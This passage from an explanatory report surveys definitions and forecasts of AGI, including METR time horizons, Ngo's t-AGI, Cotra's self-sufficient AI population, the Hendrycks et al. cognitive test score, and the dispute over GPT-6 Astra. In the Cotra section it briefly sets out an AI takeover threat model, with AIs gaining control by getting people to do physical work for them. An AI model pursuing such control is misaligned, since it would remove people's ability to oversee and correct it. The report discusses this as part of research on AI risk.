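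Today's uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, an uplift of 1.2 means a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 means 13 months. The group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs for all three himself, though he says he did not work out the results in advance.

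### Ngo's AGI with a time limit

Kokotajlo's requirement applies a time limit only to software. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed applying one to AGI itself. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. Forecasters can then measure progress towards AGI by the increase in *t*, without having to pick the day when AGI arrives.

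A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage or justify an opinion. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and do most white-collar tasks, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-month AGI would supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat people at almost everything, which makes it similar to TED-AI. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs. He thought they were close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

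Ngo chose time as the measure because he thinks staying coherent over long periods is especially difficult for both people and AI. Longer tasks also require more learning. He expects a one-day AGI to become proficient with new software and a one-month AGI to become proficient in a new field. His definition therefore covers some of what people mean by continual learning without making it a separate condition.

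METR's horizons come closest to measuring Ngo's *t*, but they cover only software, and his definition includes most cognitive tasks. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's tests is not a one-month AGI if it cannot also do month-long work such as negotiating a contract or running a laboratory.

Measured time horizons also vary within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on certain tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tests might manage 200 hours of easily checked work but only three to five hours of ordinary company work. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would need nearly two years to get from the lower figure to the higher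 one.

Kokotajlo lists two other weaknesses, though he doubts that either matters much in practice. The people timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on short ones, and the curve-fitting method can shorten a model's measured horizon after the model improves at some tasks. He worried more about cost, because METR has to pay skilled people to complete ever longer tasks, and he feared that METR would have more or less stopped measuring by 2027.

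### Transformative and self-sufficient AI

The project's milestones, like Ngo's, are all defined by what AI can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. In a 2020 report, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and her median forecast for its arrival was 2050. The AI Futures Project includes this forecast in a review of predictions about AGI and mentions the difference in definition only in a footnote.

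An AI that was superhuman at designing medicines and materials but could not run an office might transform the economy without being a TED-AI. And a TED-AI would not transform the economy while its developer kept it secret. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, which is mainly a forecast of capability. Treating the result as a date for economic transformation also requires assuming that people would put the AI to use quickly.

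At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed another target, a self-sufficient AI population, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, along with the robots, factories and power plants that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similar definition of AGI in 2025. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, so her median is no later than early 2036.

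This target demands much more physical work than TED-AI. The AIs would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and eventually replace them. To increase their numbers beyond what more efficient software allowed, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. In the long run they would also need to find new materials and sources of energy and cope with pollution from their own industry. An AI that was better than every expert at desk work could still fail to repair its power supply and buildings if nobody had built enough robots.

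Cotra chose this target because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed all humans before they could maintain their own hardware would also destroy themselves. She accepts that AIs might take control before they are self-sufficient by making people do the physical work, so she does not think safety measures should wait for self-sufficiency.

The date depends on deployment as well as ability, which Cotra considers an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, with at most a couple of years between AI having the necessary abilities and being widely used. Someone who agrees with her about what AI will be able to do, but expects power plants and mines to change much more slowly, should give a later date. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do a few jobs, and nobody is sure whether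 the AIs could manage without people.

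## "A Definition of AGI": human level as a cognitive test score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and its level in each. It scores AI on the kinds of mental ability that psychologists test in people, whereas the AI Futures Project defines its milestones by the work that AI could take over. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

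The paper has more than thirty authors, whose outlooks on AI differ. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, who often criticises AI companies' claims; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the score is based.

### Ten domains, ten points each

Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, if people who do well on a test of remembering lists also tend to do well on a test of remembering stories, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or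 implicitly.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in one of McGrew's versions of the theory, which include smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They group the remaining abilities into ten domains, each worth ten percentage points.

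| Domain | Example of what a system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
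| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech and keep a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

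### How a system earns points

Induction, or finding the rule behind something, is worth four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. To earn them, a system solves Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets of these puzzles private so that developers can't train on them, and present each set in both pictures and words. In each format, a system gets one point for reaching the human median, or two points for reaching the 90th percentile. Deduction and inferring what other people believe are worth two points each, and planning is worth one.

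The last point is for adaptation. The system sorts cards by a rule it has to guess from being told only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. To earn the point, it must make fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adaptation, but full marks for the rest of the domain.

Many of the points are all or nothing. A system that invents answers to 6% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, gets none of the four points for accuracy, whereas one that invents 4% can get all of them. AI could therefore improve for a year without its score changing, then gain several points at once.

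The named tests are mostly examples, and evaluators can replace them with better ones. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more robust than a fixed exam, which a company could train its models to pass. But different graders may give the same system different scores, so people who bet on a score also have to agree on who will grade it.

The scoring rules are also stricter than the one-sentence definition. They set a threshold at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, which about nine people in ten don't reach. Full marks for science require the top grade in at least two advanced school subjects, which only about a fifth of those who sit the exams achieve. One point is for generating short videos, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. A system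 that matched a typical graduate would fit their definition of AGI but score less than 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for specifying its human standard, but the wording and the scoring rules specify different standards.

### The zero for memory

In the tests of long-term memory storage, an evaluator shows the system something, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then questions it in a new session. The system might have to match names to faces, repeat a phone number or remember that a user wants all her emails signed off in a certain way. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests.

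Users can work around the problem by pasting a whole project into the model's input at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength (here, a large working memory) hides a weakness. This workaround takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context.

It is less clear how to score a product that saves notes and searches them later. The rules ban external tools during the memory tests, but their only example is internet search. A lenient grader might award most of the ten points to a system that stores every conversation in a file, while a strict one would award none. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be strict, since they argue that looking facts up in a database is no substitute for memory. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains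 experience.

The 57% is out of date because models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores in November. Without new scores, nobody can say how many of the missing 43 points newer models have gained, or whether any of those points are for memory.

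### Average or weakest domain

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten domains but has no long-term memory storage would average 90%, yet it would not be AGI if AGI requires competence in every domain. Superhuman ability in the other nine would not bring it any closer. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on the total score. They say such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores.

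Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the average and the weakest domain. If *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the domain scores, their generalised mean is:

*M(p)* = ((*s₁ᵖ* + *s₂ᵖ* + … + *s₁₀ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

*M(p)* is the ordinary average when *p* is 1. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and when *p* is very negative the result is close to the lowest score. Fourati averages *M(p)* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a strength in one domain can't make up for a complete failure in another. By his measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is his figure for GPT-5's ordinary average, and is one point above the published total.

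These lower figures depend on an arbitrary substitute for zero scores. When *p* is zero or negative, a single zero makes the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5 then scores 16% when *p* is 0 (the geometric mean), but it would score about 31% if he had used one thousandth. His measure shows that GPT-5's abilities are badly unbalanced, but it does not establish that GPT-5 is 24% of the way to AGI.

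If the pass mark is 100%, the average and the weakest domain give the same forecast date, because the average can reach 100% only when every domain does. If the pass mark is lower, they can give different dates. Suppose a forecaster expects nine domains to reach 100% at the end of 2028. She expects memory storage to be at zero then and to rise steadily to 100% by the end of 2034.

| What counts as AGI | Memory score needed | Her date |
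|---|---|---|
| An average of 90% | 0% | End of 2028 |
| 90% on Fourati's measure | About 36% | Early 2031 |
| An average of 95% | 50% | End of 2031 |
| At least 90% in every domain | 90% | Mid-2034 |
| 100% in every domain | 100% | End of 2034 |

Her dates span six years, though she has only one view of how the technology will develop.

### A forecast of the score

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) give a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95% under *A Definition of AGI* by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote both works, later reshared the essay and wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in these figures.

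A system that scores 95% can lose only five points, so it must have at least half of the points for memory storage. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that AI will go from zero to at least half marks in that domain by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott think that most of the remaining progress will come from ordinary research and engineering. A score of 100% may come much later than 95%, especially if the last few points are for something that developers have little reason to work on, such as keeping a beat.

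None of these are dates for automation. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This is close to AI Impacts' HLMI. They also define "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without human help and resembles the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. For example, an AI could replace every human AI researcher and still score below 100% because it lacks musical ability.

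### Whether human tests suit machines

Intelligence tests are informative about people partly because scores on different mental tasks are correlated. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on many other tasks, so a short test can stand in for a wide range of abilities. A machine that does well on the matrices may not do well on other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the human correlations may not hold for AI, and they weight every domain equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines. They also cite research showing that many AI abilities improve together as training compute increases. But GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so that pattern clearly doesn't extend to every domain.

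Equal weights reduce the reliance on any one test, but they don't show that the list of domains is complete. In the essay *Continual Learning*, Henning points out that CHC describes how people's test scores vary together, not why the abilities arise. Factor analysis depends on differences between people, so it would not detect an ability that all healthy adults had to the same degree. Psychologists had no need to test whether an adult could work towards the same goal for a month, but the question is important for AI. The battery contains no month-long project, so a system could score 100% without showing that it can finish one.

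The score is useful for finding weaknesses in AI. The domains give evaluators a list of abilities that was not chosen to make current AI look good, and the memory tests exposed a weakness that exams in law or mathematics would have missed. The score is less suitable for deciding when AI has reached human level, because that requires the list to be complete.

### Storing, learning and learning quickly

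Long-term memory storage is the closest of the ten domains to continual learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same. Henning separates them. A program that writes facts to an external memory and retrieves them when needed might do well on the memory tests, but continual learning also means improving through experience and applying the lessons to new situations.

The tests mostly support Henning. Eight of the ten points are for recalling or recognising something the evaluator presented earlier. The other two are for applying a user's preferences and for carrying out a procedure, such as a cipher, that someone taught the system days before. These two go beyond storing facts, but the user or teacher still states most of the rules. No point depends on whether the system improves with practice, so a score of ten would not show continual learning in Henning's sense.

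Henning also argues that the zero makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can extend a trend in mathematics or vision, but a row of zeros has no trend to extend. He concludes that if AGI needs continual learning, any confident timeline is an illusion. However, GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and about two years later GPT-5 scored seven, four and six points in three of them. Nobody could have predicted those gains from GPT-4's zeros, so Henning is right that the scores alone don't give a date. But a zero doesn't mean that progress is far off, particularly when all-or-nothing marking can hide partial success. Khoja and Henning use the same definition and scores but disagree about whether researchers already have the ideas they need to fix memory.

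Another criticism is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, rather than having a large collection of skills. A system that learned algebra from a million worked examples gets the same credit as one that needed fifty. A system whose skills are fixed after training may also cope badly when circumstances change, as when a new tax law makes half of an accountant's habits wrong. Only a few tests measure quick learning directly. Induction and adaptation are together worth five points, and a system that failed adaptation completely could still score 99%. The memory tests partly measure quick learning too, because the system usually gets only one chance to take in the material.

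How much this omission matters depends on what the forecast is for. If a job hardly changes, an employer has little reason to care how many examples the system needed to learn it. In research or management, where last year's experience may be a poor guide, slow learning could keep a system with a very high score from replacing anyone.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues combine range and skill in a single number. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, had rated the two separately in a scheme called Levels of AGI. The scheme is a table with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a narrow system at the fourth of the five levels. According to *Towards Building Specialized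 Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The table shows roughly where some of the targets from earlier sections would fall in the general column.

| Level | Standard of performance | General system or target |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled person | AI systems of about 2024 |
| Competent | The median skilled adult | OpenAI's charter, if "humans" means typical workers |
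| Expert | The 90th percentile of skilled adults | The LEAP panel's AGI |
| Virtuoso | The 99th percentile | TED-AI |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Artificial superintelligence |

"Human-level" could reasonably mean Competent, Expert or Virtuoso, so two forecasters who use the phrase may be two rows apart. Even Competent is a demanding level, because it compares the system with people who have the relevant skill. A Competent system translates as well as the median translator. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do, which doesn't include translating, so it belongs somewhere between Emerging and Competent. A score of 100% on the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues falls between Competent and Expert, because some tests require only typical adult performance and others require the 90th percentile. AI Impacts' HLMI doesn't fit in the table because it includes physical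 work.

The scheme requires a minimum level of performance on "most tasks", so it is unclear how to classify the system with nine perfect domains. It could be Superhuman if memory is just one kind of task among many, but it might not even be Competent if being general requires learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, which would let forecasters describe this one as very broad but incomplete.

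Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance. A hospital might let an Expert system suggest diagnoses but not act on them, and the system would still be rated Expert. A forecast of Expert AGI is therefore not a forecast of when AI will work unsupervised.

Google DeepMind has since moved closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy of human mental abilities and argues that earlier efforts missed part of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. *A Definition of AGI* lacks such a comparison, since it reports total scores for two models but none for people. If a few hundred graduates took the whole battery, forecasters would know what a well-educated adult scores and could use that as the pass mark instead of 100%.

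## GPT-6 Astra: the dispute over whether the target has been reached

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the same day that he personally believed AGI had arrived. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said without qualification that it had. Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI. Astra meets some published definitions and falls short of others, and for many of them nobody has run a proper test.

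### What Brockman and Huang said

"For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. These statements are consistent if his own threshold is lower than most people's.

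Press reports differ on which definition of AGI Jensen Huang had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2026) says OpenAI once defined AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) says the charter's wording is "most economically valuable work". A system might be smarter than most people and still do little of the world's paid work, and being able to do most of that work is a much lower bar than being able to do all of it.

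Earlier in 2026, Brockman had been more specific. R&D World reports that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, by which he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra does not quite meet that definition. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done through typed commands. Test designers choose difficult tasks, though, so Astra probably fails less often in ordinary use.

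Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and gave no definition. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra's training and had invested 30 billion dollars in OpenAI in February. The Next Web points out that these interests give Huang a reason to use a low threshold for AGI, though they do not make his claim false.

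Huang had accepted a low standard for AGI in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company would not have to stay that valuable, giving the example of an app that is briefly popular and then dies away. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. So he was claiming that AI could have one big commercial success, as many people with luck and a good idea have had, while denying that it could do his own job.

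Even this modest target may still be unmet. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) that it would remain hypothetical until an agent, or one person with an AI model, had built such a company. Roytburg also notes that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar benchmark. Huang had used a far more demanding benchmark in 2024, when, according to TRT World, he predicted that within five years AI would do well on every test anyone could list.

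### Astra against the definitions

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, compares Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. The society finds that neither man's statement includes a definition or a standard of evidence.

It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form a computer could check. The same warning applies to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from Anthropic's Claude.

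The most lenient definition in the dispute comes from a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford. They argued that language models had already reached AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that learning language makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. Astra obviously meets this definition, and so did ChatGPT. The table compares it with stricter definitions.

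| Definition or test | What it requires | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 essay | Abilities beyond what developers directly trained | Met, as by earlier models |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Untested; earlier GPT models provide some evidence |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving unfamiliar games without instructions | Met with one kind of testing software, unmet with another |
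| ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Untested beyond those games |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Probably unmet; not measured directly |
| The Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten varied tasks | Unmet so far; most of the tasks untested |
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs that people are paid to do | Unmet in full |
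| The coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Untested; it would need a robot |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% on a battery of cognitive tests | Untested |

Passing the imitation game would in any case be weak evidence of human-level AI. Kahn recalls that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 despite having hardly any other human abilities.

### One model, two scores

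ARC-AGI-3 is the most impressive evidence for Astra. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a solution. ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

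ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the harness controls what survives from one request to the next:

- The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write.
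- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it grows long. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

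A forecast that "a model" will solve ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the system includes OpenAI's memory software. There is a good case for including it. People playing the game remember what they tried a minute ago, and none of ARC Prize's human players had to rebuild their understanding from notes before each move. People who use Astra at work also use it with software around it.

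One argument for the lower score is that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, which makes the comparison fair. Another is that deciding what to write down may be part of the ability in question. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and Astra could not solve all of them.

The system being tested can also be defined more broadly, to include tools the model makes. In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such help. But the model wrote the tools itself, and an employer would be unlikely to mark down a programmer for doing the same.

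Astra also learned the games efficiently. Through the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. If "human-level" meant learning a new puzzle game as quickly as an ordinary person, Astra would have reached it.

ARC Prize defines AGI much more broadly than success at these games, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, whereas a new manager may spend months finding out what the goals are. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated the caution for Astra, writing "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of changing its standard to exclude Astra, because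 it first gave this caution before any model did well.

### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

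They describe four of the tasks as ones ordinary adults can do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most accomplished people can do. The list seems to follow that order.

| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
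| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

The rules let the judges count a task that no company has tried, if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This avoids a weakness of the Metaculus questions, which can stay open simply because nobody runs a test. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

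Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the bet's ten tasks, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. He has a stake in the bet, and his count is not a ruling by its judges. There is partial evidence on a few tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but a clarification to the bet suggests that passing it would take success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 games and Astra's assisted run through *Portal* are relevant to the video game task, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

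Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks 20 months before Astra existed, so the list wasn't a reaction to it. But Forrester is right about the difficulty. A system that managed every task in the ordinary and expert groups would have six, and would still need two from the hardest group to pass. Almost no human could do that. Failing the test therefore wouldn't show that Astra is below human level, although being unable to follow the plot of a film would be a real gap.

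Others expect to find such gaps. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there were no trivial things an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Researchers could test this prediction in a few afternoons.

### Most economically valuable work

None of the results that the AGI Society collects measures how much of the whole economy's work AI can do, so they can't show whether OpenAI's charter definition has been met. The definition is harder to meet than it looks because it does not exclude physical work. Suppose that 40% of economically valuable work, measured by wages, needs a body. A software-only system would then have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work to cover more than half of the total.

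The charter also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", so completing a task is not enough. For example, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one anecdote about an older model, so it proves little about Astra. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

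The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005. Under his employment test, a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Astra can't fully pass this test without robots. Nilsson's measure still has an advantage over the charter's because it gives a percentage that can rise from year to year, so nobody has to decide which day AGI arrived.

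Marcus makes a related argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He writes that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, which he finds hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so low returns are weak evidence about what it can do.

Halperin looks to interest rates instead, because investors can react to a technology before firms adopt it. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a percentage point to inflation-adjusted interest rates. Astra's release hardly moved these rates, so investors apparently did not expect it to transform the economy. This counts against calling Astra transformative AI, but investors could be wrong, and a machine could equal a well-educated adult without causing growth of 10% a year.

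### When the definition had money attached

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any model short of AGI, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would reportedly decide when AGI had arrived. Their 2023 contract defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites.

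By that test, AGI was a long way off. OpenAI reportedly had 13 billion dollars in revenue in 2025, burned 8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn 100 billion dollars from a mediocre assistant with enough subscribers, or lose money on a brilliant one in a price war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI might be the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

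In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In a joint statement in February 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

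Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies.

Brockman could therefore say "we're there" in September without affecting those payments. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong financial reason to contest it. The change removed a motive for OpenAI to declare AGI too early. It also ended the only arrangement that would have required outside experts to rule on a particular system with billions of dollars at stake.

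### An incoherent idea or a vague one

The argument has continued since September. Hassabis in October and Legg in November both forecast AGI as still to come, which makes sense only if they think Astra has not met their definitions. The weaker of the two Metaculus questions was also still open in late October.

One explanation is that AGI was never a coherent idea. People can agree about every one of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so more testing will not settle it. Agüera y Arcas judges a model by the range of things it can do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. A model could improve for years by Agüera y Arcas' standard without getting any closer to meeting Bach's. The people building these systems have doubts too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,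 has called AGI "a very sloppy term", and Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived. If there is no such moment, the word mainly helps companies advertise, and forecasters would do better without it.

The other explanation is that AGI is a vague idea, and its vagueness did not matter until recently. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares working toward AGI to driving to the Bay Area. Someone setting out from New York can drive west for days without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, which are about an hour apart, but near the end she needs an address. Bostrom similarly told TRT World in 2024 that the details of the terrain begin to matter as you get closer to the surface. Ord makes the same point by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain.

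On this view, disagreement over Astra is what one would expect as systems get close to AGI. A 1990s chess program met none of the definitions in the first table, and nobody argued about whether it was AGI. Astra meets some of them. A system that could do every job, with robots for the physical ones, would meet nearly all of them. Bach's standard is an exception, because such a system might still need far more training material than a person. If the idea of AGI were incoherent, one would not expect its definitions to rank systems so sensibly.

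Irving's comparison fits the evidence better, because most of the definitions point in the same general direction. But it gives little support to the September claims. Huang said the target had been reached without defining it, and the definition he had given in March described a target that few others were pursuing.

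## How continual learning is defined and measured

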